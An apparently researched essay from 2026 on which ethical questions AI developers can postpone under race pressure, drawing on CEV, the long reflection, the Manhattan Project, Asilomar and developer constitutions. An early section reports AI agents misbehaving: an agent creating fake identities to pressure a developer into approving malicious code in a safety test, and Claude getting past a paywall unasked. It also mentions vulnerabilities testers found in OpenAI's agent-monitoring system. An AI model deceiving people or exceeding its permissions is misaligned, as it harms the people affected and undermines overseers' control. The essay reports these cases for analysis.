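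The number of incidents can also rise while the rate of bad behaviour falls. If agents misbehaved in one task in 1,000 last year and in one in 5,000 this year, but carried out 20 times as many tasks, the number of incidents would quadruple. Each incident could also do more harm, because companies give more capable agents access to more important systems.

Several incidents in the months after Rinehart's article showed how serious the remaining faults could be. One was the hacking that OpenAI disclosed in July. METR investigated how agents had reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute said it found no evidence of real-world harm. In another case, Claude bypassed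 a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia for an internal project, although nobody had asked it to.

These cases don't refute the trend in the scores, because they don't show how often models misbehave, and closer scrutiny would uncover more faults even if models were improving. But they did lead Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings. In August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, the company changed it from "very low" to "low". Rinehart himself had cautioned that the trend might not continue in much more capable models.

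He also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, stopping development would also stop the learning that makes later systems safer. The incidents of 2026 partly fit this view, since companies could investigate them and then change their systems. But this only works if someone notices a mistake while it can still be corrected. When METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal agents, they found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

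## Which ethical questions can wait and which cannot

OpenAI could fix the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found in its monitoring system. An ethical mistake may be harder to fix, particularly if a powerful AI system acts on it everywhere before anyone objects. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore want developers to decide as little as possible now and to leave the deepest moral questions until people understand them better. But a developer can postpone some questions only by settling others first, and training a model settles several of them by default.

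### Letting an AI work out what people would want

Indirect normativity means specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (*Indirect normativity*, Effective Altruism Forum wiki). A developer that takes this approach doesn't have to know whether liberty matters more than happiness, but it does have to specify a way to find out.

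The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's "volition", which is to have box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky's AI would apply the same reasoning to all of humanity, predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed, and leave options open where the future depended on choices that humanity had not yet made.

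Yudkowsky wanted to protect the future from the programmers' moral errors. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and something that seems harmless today may horrify future generations. A programmer who wrote ten moral rules into an AI would preserve any mistake in them. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI could replace even the procedure it was given if people would, on reflection, want a different one.

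Yudkowsky writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers would still have to define "know more" precisely enough for a machine to apply it, and choose whose wishes count at the start. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive and let the result determine whether to add chimpanzees. He rejects giving each person a separate wish because people couldn't use that version to redesign the whole arrangement later, whereas a collective procedure could still hand power to individuals.

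Another choice is whether someone should inspect the predicted outcome and have the power to stop it. An inspector might prevent a disaster, but might also prevent moral progress. Yudkowsky points out that the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

The proposal also doesn't postpone any of the technical alignment work, because a system that doesn't reliably pursue the aims its developers specify won't reliably pursue this one. Yudkowsky considered the technical work the harder problem and warned that arguing about an AI's goals was a tempting distraction from it.

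A shared procedure could make a race less intense, because it would hardly matter who finished first if every developer planned to use the same one. In Armstrong's model, teams take more precautions when they mind a rival's success less. Yudkowsky hoped to give people no motive to fight over the starting point, though he didn't know whether even the most cautious projects could agree on one. Each developer would also have to trust the others to carry out the procedure properly.

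In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", Nick Bostrom suggested that thinkers leave some of the eternal questions to more capable successors and work in the meantime on making sure that such successors exist. On this view, the choice of which questions to work on depends partly on when the answers are needed. A complete theory of the good life might wait for centuries, but before an AI receives orders, its developers need a rule for when it should refuse them.

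### Reflecting before the largest choices

The long reflection is a proposed period, perhaps tens of thousands of years long, in which humanity itself works out what is ultimately of value before it takes an irreversible step, such as spreading to the stars. This description comes from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and is cited in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have popularised the idea. In Ord's version, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a low level, then reflects, and only then tries to achieve its full potential.

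Ord explained in the comments on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he meant the long reflection to happen before anyone builds superintelligence. It would therefore postpone superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal needs a superintelligence to carry it out.

Critics doubt that people could begin the long reflection without making the choices they want to postpone. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* attributes this objection to the economist Robin Hanson and to Felix Stocker, who wrote *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. The objection is that humanity must first remove nearly all existential risk, which would almost certainly require irreversible decisions about matters such as global government and enhancing human intelligence. These are among the decisions the reflection was supposed to inform.

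Hanson also argues that many small choices add up within decades to changes that nobody can realistically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something close to a world government. People who grew up under it might come to see a static society as ideal. If ending that government required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, which would be a form of the lock-in it was created to prevent.

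Ord replies that he and MacAskill never proposed to ban all change. Ordinary technologies and choices would continue, and only radical ones, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, would wait until people had assessed them. This answers much of Hanson's objection, because banning a few projects is far less intrusive than banning all change. But governments would still have to stop every developer from building superintelligence for as long as the reflection lasted, so the long reflection depends on humanity having already found a way to end the race.

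### Questions that get an answer by default

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider whether people could concentrate on alignment and leave everything else to an aligned superintelligence. They think this works for some problems, such as drug discovery, where people searching by hand today will achieve little compared with later AI systems. It doesn't work for problems that arrive before the superintelligence does, or that people can influence only before then.

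"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the pressure on decision-makers with a twentieth century that runs at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have led the administration to take a different and much riskier course.

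Developers already have to decide **whose instructions an AI follows**. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a system that has to obey both the US Constitution and the President. Its developer must decide how confident the system should be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before refusing it. A system that always obeys could help a president seize power, while one that refuses on weak suspicion would put its own judgement above that of elected officials. Even if the developer specifies nothing, the system will either obey or refuse such an order.

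The choice of an AI adviser's character also affects how well people can deliberate about later choices. An adviser that flatters a politician will make bad plans look better, while one that raises objections may lead the politician to reconsider. Developers that leave an adviser's character unexamined may therefore make it harder to correct their other mistakes.

The question of **moral status**, or whether an AI's own interests matter morally, may be hard to postpone. Nobody knows what would make a machine conscious, but companies have commercial reasons to make their systems act as if the question were settled. Customers may want companions that seem to have feelings, while a developer may find it convenient to train a system to deny that it is sentient or to say that it enjoys serving people. Either kind of training makes the system's statements less useful as evidence. A developer that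 wanted to keep the question open could avoid rewarding either answer and keep records of how the system behaved before such training.

Granting rights too quickly could also be hard to undo. If every copy of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Giving AI systems more freedom could make a takeover easier, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it could also give the systems less reason to deceive people. Waiting for a full theory of consciousness doesn't avoid the choice about rights, because the law already treats AI systems without rights as property.

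Early agreement matters most on the question of **who holds power**. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything. It could instead agree with its rivals that it will get 20 percent of the power whoever wins. If the value of power rises with the square root of a country's share, and total control is worth 1, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2. Every country in that position should prefer the guarantee. But a country that had already won would be giving up 1 for 0.45, so it would have no selfish reason to share. The agreement therefore has to be made before anyone knows who will win, and it has to bind the winner afterwards.

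A person or group could also seize power with AI well short of superintelligence. They would then control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI could make their rule unusually durable. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them, but automated forces could remain loyal indefinitely, and a regime could copy the values of its AI systems exactly from one generation to the next.

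Some people will also lose their influence before the largest decisions have to be made. Machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for a company they consider reckless, but refusing will matter much less once AI does their jobs.

A few questions can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, since both will probably come late. Countries could also agree to temporarily ban sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which would keep the question of who owns the stars open until people had better advice. Part of the work on space is still urgent, because in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years.

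### When waiting is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how competition affects the choice between deciding and deliberating. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a developer has to make an irreversible ethical choice, and these are the values of the possible outcomes by its own standards:

- deciding now is worth 60
- deciding after a year of deliberation is worth 90
- having a rival decide first is worth 40

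If *p* is the chance that a rival decides first, waiting is worth

90(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 90 − 50*p*.

Waiting is better than deciding now if *p* is below 60 percent. At 20 percent, waiting to deliberate is worth 80, which is 20 more than deciding now.

Waiting is riskier for a developer when its rivals are close behind. Suppose a rival can't decide a question until it has caught up, and then has a 10 percent chance each month of deciding it first.

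| Rival's position at the start | Chance that it decides first within the year | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months behind | 27% | 76 |
| 6 months behind | 47% | 67 |
| 3 months behind | 61% | 59 |
| Level | 72% | 54 |

Adding rivals also raises the chance that one of them decides first. With two independent rivals, each six months behind, that chance is 72 percent, the same as with a single rival that is level.

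A developer with a three-month lead would do better to decide now than to deliberate for a full year, but it could also deliberate for part of the year. If its understanding improves evenly, its decision is worth 67.5 after three months, before any rival can act. A fourth month would lower the expected value to 67, because the better understanding no longer makes up for the risk of a rival acting. A short lead is therefore most useful for questions on which a few months of thought would help.

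If a common rule reduced the chance of being pre-empted to 10 percent, waiting would be worth 85 even for evenly matched rivals. Each would also have less reason to break the rule than in a prisoner's dilemma, because it prefers its own considered decision to its own hasty one. But the rule would have to settle who decides when the year ends, or the rivals would race to decide first on that day.

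The calculation changes when a decision can be reversed. Suppose people have a 50 percent chance of later correcting a hasty decision and raising its value to 90.

- If this is true only of the rival's decision, being pre-empted is worth 65 on average. That is more than deciding now, so waiting always pays.
- If it is true only of the developer's own decision, deciding now is worth 75, and waiting pays only when *p* is below 30 percent.
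- If it is true of both, the threshold returns to 60 percent, but less is at stake.

A developer gains more time to deliberate when its rivals can't take irreversible actions than when it can reverse its own. Limiting irreversible actions by all developers would reduce the pressure on each to decide before the others, even if research continued at the same pace.

The result also depends on how much worse the developer thinks its rival's decision would be. If it values the rival's decision at 55 instead of 40, it should wait unless the chance of being pre-empted is more than 86 percent. A developer that exaggerates its rivals' bad intentions will therefore give up deliberation too easily.

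### Whether more time would bring agreement

The figure of 90 is right only if deliberation improves the decision, and it may not. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with Yudkowsky's proposal: human values may not converge, and the proposal would be difficult to implement. If people who knew more and thought longer still disagreed, either an AI could act only on the few wishes they shared, or someone would have to choose among the conflicting ones.

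Dai (2026) argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that time alone may not be enough for people to correct their moral mistakes, because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, often use moral views to compete for status, and are easily misled by flattery or plausible arguments. A thousand years of reflection could make a mistake more popular instead.

One commenter on Dai's essay adds that the outcome may depend on the order in which people learn things. Someone who reads Western philosophy first may understand Eastern philosophy differently from someone who starts with Eastern philosophy, even if both eventually read the same books. Two groups could then deliberate with equal care and still reject each other's conclusions, and more time wouldn't show which group was right.

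Ord is more hopeful because of the moral progress of the past three thousand years, when few people had the freedom to think about such questions. Dai is hopeful for the same reason but considers the progress mysterious. Another commenter offers a less encouraging explanation, that technology made it easier to behave well and cameras helped expose bad behaviour. Most people say they oppose cruelty to animals, for example, but still pay for it. If that explanation is right, a pause in technology might slow moral progress instead of giving it time.

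The history is inconclusive, but the calculation can include that uncertainty. If there is only a 50 percent chance that a year of deliberation improves the decision, waiting without being pre-empted is worth 75 on average, and waiting is the better choice only if the chance of being pre-empted is below 43 percent.

People can also agree about what to leave open without agreeing about what is good. A Catholic and a utilitarian may never share a moral theory, but both could oppose letting one company choose a theory for everyone. Ord thinks the full reflection would ideally take thousands of years, so no plausible delay in the AI race would allow enough time for it. But a year might be enough to draft rules for unlawful orders or to negotiate an agreement about sharing power.

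### What delay costs people alive now

A delay in AI development harms people who are ill or poor today but may mostly benefit later generations. Bostrom was already weighing the advantages and disadvantages of speeding up or slowing down superintelligence in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006).

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 percent of everyone alive. Suppose also that the only alternative to success is a disaster that kills everyone. The delay would then prevent more deaths among people alive today than it caused if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, far more than this threshold.

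A delay purely for moral deliberation has no comparable benefit for someone who will die before it ends. In the illustration, if waiting makes every outcome worse by 10 for the developer, waiting is better only when the chance of being pre-empted is below 40 percent, rather than 60. Ord would reduce the harm from waiting by using narrower and safer AI tools during the delay. These might produce many of the cures, but people who hope that superintelligence will greatly extend their lives would still lose most of what they wanted.

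### Whether AI could speed up philosophy

The conflict would be less serious if AI could do centuries of moral thinking in a few months. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no physical experiments, so it could proceed quickly. Superintelligent systems might devise ways to make AI better at it. And an AI could plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know things about philosophy.

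Dai has long been more worried. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy to the hands in early AI-generated pictures, which often had four or six fingers even when the rest looked convincing. An AI could likewise be excellent at science and poor at philosophy. The comparison may understate the difficulty, because anyone can spot a sixth finger, but philosophers often disagree about which argument is mistaken.

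Even if AI speeds up philosophy, it may speed up technology more. People would then do more moral thinking per year but less per new technology, just as alignment research can fall behind while getting faster.

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, which dates from 2019, Dai describes five ways in which AI development might still get philosophy right:

- People solve the important problems first and program in the answers.
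- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematics, and program that in.
- AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from people.
- Everyone stops before irreversible steps such as space colonisation and reflects for as long as necessary.
- AI systems obey their users, and enough of those users care about philosophy.

Competition makes each of these harder. The first two need time, and the fourth needs everyone to stop. In the last, companies that compete for users have a reason to allow whatever users ask for, even when those users are taking risks with their own values or other people's. Dai also expects developers to invest more in technical than philosophical ability, because customers will pay more for technical ability.

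The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned part of Dai's argument in a discussion of it. Philosophy already lags behind technology, so the argument requires a reason to think that AI will widen the gap. Shah suspected that AI might narrow it, since people are only barely capable of philosophy and AI may have more room to improve on them there. He called these intuitions fragile, and nobody has yet measured whether the gap will widen or narrow.

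Checking an AI's answers to ethical questions may be harder than producing them. Dai sees no safe way to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones without a better understanding of philosophical reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, much as Carlsmith does for alignment research, that an AI could first earn trust on questions whose answers people can verify, such as forecasts and mathematics. But an AI may be good at mathematics because it could check its answers during training, and philosophy lacks that kind of feedback.

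Some philosophical work is easier to check. People can often recognise a counterexample even if they would never have thought of it themselves. AI could therefore help a developer find cases where its rule for refusing orders gives absurd results. Letting the AI choose a complete moral theory and then act on it would be much riskier.

Good advice also has to reach people who will use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already improve their decisions by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. Leaders may treat AI advisers the same way and follow only the advice they already find appealing.

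## How teams in a hurry have handled ethical questions

A team that leaves an ethical question unresolved during a race may lack the time to think about it, have no interest in it, or have considered it and chosen to keep it open. More time would help only if the team lacked time. Two well-documented cases from the twentieth century are the physicists who built the atomic bomb and the biologists who stopped some of their own experiments while competing for discoveries.

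### The bomb after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project was the American-led wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) attributed the programme's speed to the fear that Germany would build a bomb first and use it without scruple. By late 1944, it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. The Americans carried on, and in August 1945 they bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

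Joseph Rotblat worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and he wanted the bomb only as a deterrent to Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir he wrote 40 years later, he recalls asking to leave when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he had left.

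Rotblat pieced together from other conversations why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others hoped to end the war with Japan quickly and planned to take up the question in peacetime. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

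None of these reasons is a shortage of time. Most of the scientists lacked interest. Those who were waiting for the test may have believed they were keeping the question open, but they put off thinking about it while the decision went ahead. On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic energy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The first test took place on 16 July. A scientist who joined the debate after the test was six weeks too late to influence that recommendation and had three weeks left before the bombing of Hiroshima.

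Rotblat's account is one man's memory of people he disagreed with, though Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* also attributes much of the decision to continue to inertia. Some evidence suggests that haste mattered too. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), the physicist Richard Feynman said late in life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

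Byers also contrasts Los Alamos, where people were rushing to assemble the bombs, with the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. The Chicago scientists had solved most of their main problems, worked at a slower pace, and debated the bomb's consequences much more. Both laboratories belonged to the same project in the same war, so the contrast supports the view that people with more time think more about ethics. But Chicago also had Leo Szilard and James Franck, two senior scientists determined to raise the subject. And for secrecy, the Army ordered the younger Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes, which would have hindered debate however much time they had.

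Scientists at Los Alamos made time for one such discussion while they were building the atomic bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, the physicist Robert Wilson recalls calling a meeting in early 1945 about the impact of "the gadget", as the scientists called the bomb. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, warned him that it would get him into trouble with the security officers, then came and dominated the discussion. About 20 people asked why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

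They decided to go on because the founding conference of the United Nations was due to open in April. The group reasoned that delegates who didn't know such a weapon was possible would plan the peace on a false basis, and that the military might keep the bomb secret afterwards. The group had considered the question carefully, but its answer replaced one deadline with another. The project missed the new deadline too, but the work continued, and the first test came almost 12 weeks after the conference opened.

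The project's leaders had reasons to continue besides beating Germany to the bomb. Byers quotes a March 1945 record by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, of a conversation with the undersecretary of war. In it, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also said that flinching from using the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Military planners had discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target as early as May 1943.

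The team therefore kept hurrying after the race with Germany was over. But we can't infer from this how it would have behaved with no rival at all, because the war with Japan went on and some leaders were already thinking about the next rival. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

### Who was heard in 1945

Franck's committee of seven Chicago scientists finished its report on 11 June 1945. They argued, mainly from the long-term interests of the United States, that an unannounced attack on Japan would start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on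 a barren island. The government could then hear what its own public and other countries thought before deciding whether to use the bomb in the war. This would have kept the question open, because the government would not have bombed a city during the deliberation.

The Interim Committee had already made its recommendation when Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was away. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, according to *The Franck Report* (2017), an article by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

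The committee did hear from its own panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that some fellow scientists wanted a demonstration, but they could think of none that was likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power had created. Five days later, the committee agreed with the panel, according to a government history published by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

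The day after the first atomic test, Szilard and 69 co-signers argued in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly announced terms of surrender, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then. Szilard explained in a letter to colleagues, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations" because a short text couldn't settle the arguments about expediency. Neither President Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

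The signers' doubts were common in Chicago. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports a July poll of 150 scientists there. Only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, while 46 percent preferred a "military demonstration" in Japan and 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States. Both kinds of demonstration would have been followed by a new chance for Japan to surrender before full use of the bomb. A military demonstration could have meant bombing a real target, so the poll doesn't show how many scientists opposed an attack on a city.

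Scientists working on an urgent weapon could still reason carefully about ethics, but their arguments came late and mostly failed to reach the people who decided. A few more weeks might have got the petition to Truman, but time alone would probably not have changed the Interim Committee's advice, because it had already considered and rejected a demonstration.

### Competing biologists who stopped

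In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces, making recombinant DNA. The field was fiercely competitive. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a 1971 meeting where James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, confronted Andrew Lewis, a young virologist who had not shared some hybrid viruses he thought might be dangerous. Watson listed ways to force him to hand them over. The next year, two Stanford University departments sent similar findings to the same journal at almost the same time.

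In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could carry it into new hosts. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium, which ended in February 1975 when about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the work under strict guidelines.

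The biologists stopped even though no law required it, so strong competition doesn't always prevent restraint. The terms made stopping easier. Berg's committee asked everyone to wait, so nobody expected to fall behind a rival, and most of the field's other experiments could continue. The committee also called for a conference early the next year, which gave people reason to expect a short pause. The scientists were competing mainly for credit, whereas AI companies also compete for enormous revenues. In 2004, Berg doubted that a similar conference could settle newer disputes, partly because economic interests had become more important.

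### What the organisers left off the agenda

The Asilomar conference dealt with the danger to laboratory workers, the public and the environment. It left out biological warfare, genetic screening and the alteration of human genes. Berg defends this, arguing that such uses were still far off and that a three-day meeting had to focus on the experiments scientists were already planning. The organisers accepted that others would deal with the remaining issues "as they became imminent and estimable".

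Lack of time explains part of this, but the organisers had chosen the meeting's length themselves. Much of the hurry at the end came from fear of outside control. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists they could be legally liable for accidents and the government would insist on a say. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and the participants approved it just before lunch the next day. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording.

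Ignorance of the wider questions doesn't explain the narrow agenda either. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates, dates the peak of the argument over humanity's biological future to the early 1970s. Berg had discussed such questions in 1970 over dinner with Leon Kass, who was about to publish a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology, and the two later wrote to each other about the conversation.

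The organisers showed less interest in letting other people influence the decision. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, which argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the work wisely on their own and called for public participation. The conference never formally discussed it. The biologist Matthew Meselson, an expert on biological warfare, wasn't there. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls his absence surprising and notes that Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants personally. Berg writes that the participants had a stake in not letting others set the rules.

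The records therefore best fit a deliberate, though partly self-interested, choice to postpone these questions. Postponing the question of human gene therapy kept it open, because nobody could yet perform the therapy. The US National Institutes of Health had also set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, which in February 1990, 15 years after Asilomar, was considering an experiment that put a recombinant gene into patients. Postponement was riskier for biological weapons, because once research resumed, the techniques could spread to people who might misuse them, whether or not anyone had thought about how to prevent it.

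### What AI developers settle and leave open

AI developers have to write down some of their ethical choices because they train models to follow them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. Anthropic writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously, with "less commercial pressure" and more attention to the moral status of AI systems. The company lists competition, limited time and resources, and immature science among the things that constrain how it treats Claude, but accepts responsibility for its actions.

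This admission is direct evidence that a developer believes haste has affected its ethical choices. It could also serve as an excuse, since it attributes those choices partly to circumstances. But a company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to include it.

The constitution settles some questions firmly. For now, Claude should place a higher priority on not undermining human oversight than on its broader ethical judgement. It should also never do certain things, such as help make weapons capable of mass casualties, however persuasive the argument.

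Anthropic deliberately leaves other questions open. It uses words such as "good" in their ordinary sense instead of choosing a moral theory, and hopes to avoid irreversible bets until people understand ethics better. It takes no position on whether Claude is conscious, and asks, without answering, what the company and the model owe each other. It also wants to put off deciding whether to give AI systems power that people could never take back. Waiting does preserve that choice, as long as other developers don't make it first.

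The question of models' moral status is harder to leave open because Anthropic trains, sells and retires models in the meantime. The company has promised to preserve the weights of models it has released and to interview models before retiring them. In its constitution, it apologises to any model it may already have harmed or wronged. Preserving the weights would make some mistakes easier to correct, but if Claude has interests that matter, Anthropic has already been affecting them.

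OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the basis for the others, and it largely settles whose aims a model serves. A model should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and should normally treat people's instructions as the best evidence of what they value.

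OpenAI leaves more to the model's judgement when instructions run out, because it expects capable models to meet situations that no rule anticipates. This is a considered reason, but leaving a question to a model doesn't postpone it, because the model answers it every time a user raises it and OpenAI can only correct the pattern afterwards. The company took a different approach to AI consciousness. The 2025 version of its instructions told models to treat the subject as a matter of debate and not to claim confidently that they had or lacked experiences. This kept the question open in what models say, but people still answer it in practice by how they treat models.

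The two documents mostly support the explanation that developers deliberately chose which questions to leave open. But companies write such documents to explain their choices, so the documents naturally contain reasons. They seldom show which questions the writers dropped because a release was due, so Anthropic's remark about limited time is more informative than its arguments for caution.

### Teams that companies closed and founded

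Microsoft, which builds OpenAI's models into its products, once had an ethics and society team of about 30 people. It cut the team to about seven in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023.

| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Closed its ethics and society team | Other responsible-AI staff would carry on the work |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Broke up its AGI Readiness team | The team's leader was leaving to work independently |
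| April 2025 | Anthropic | Announced a research programme on model welfare | Models had become capable enough to make the question worth studying |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Broke up its Mission Alignment team, founded in September 2024 | Routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company |

The Microsoft case has the clearest evidence of haste. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting after the 2022 cuts, in which a vice president told the team that company leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said the pressures remained the same. He was speaking to the people affected by the decision, not making a public statement. Microsoft said it had increased its responsible-AI staff elsewhere, so it may have moved some of the work closer to its products, but the ethics team lost the independence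 to question those products from outside.

OpenAI's closures of its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams are harder to interpret. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, said he left to publish more freely and to reduce the bias that came from working for a developer. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. His departure suggests that a company can restrict this kind of work even when it pays for it, much as security rules did at Los Alamos. The Mission Alignment team's members moved to other jobs in the company, and its leader became chief futurist. A company might reorganise in this way because it had lost interest in long-term questions or because it wanted to spread the work among more teams.

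Anthropic's AI welfare programme is evidence that competition does not inevitably make a company neglect ethics. The company hired its first AI welfare researcher in 2024, and in August 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. However, these measures took few resources, and a small team can study AI welfare without delaying a release. Delaying a profitable model because of an unanswered ethical question about it would be stronger evidence of restraint.

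## Whether slowing down would yield usable time

AI developers did delay some models in 2026, but to work on security and alignment rather than ethical questions. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The value of such a delay depends on how much it postpones when AI becomes dangerous, and on what people do with the extra weeks.

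### What each proposal would do to the calendar

In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but the tools would give governments and companies the option later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The tools wouldn't add any time by themselves, but companies are unlikely to keep to a slowdown that nobody can verify.

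In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with roughly the access of an employee. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Evaluators don't slow research, so the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would have to come from the agreements between developers and between governments.

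Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

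Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that, in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, a 60-day wait for each new AI model delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Research continues during each wait with the best older model, so a single 60-day wait sets progress back by much less than 60 days. But each wait also makes every later model arrive a little later, and these delays add up.

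In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives similar estimates for the waits. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

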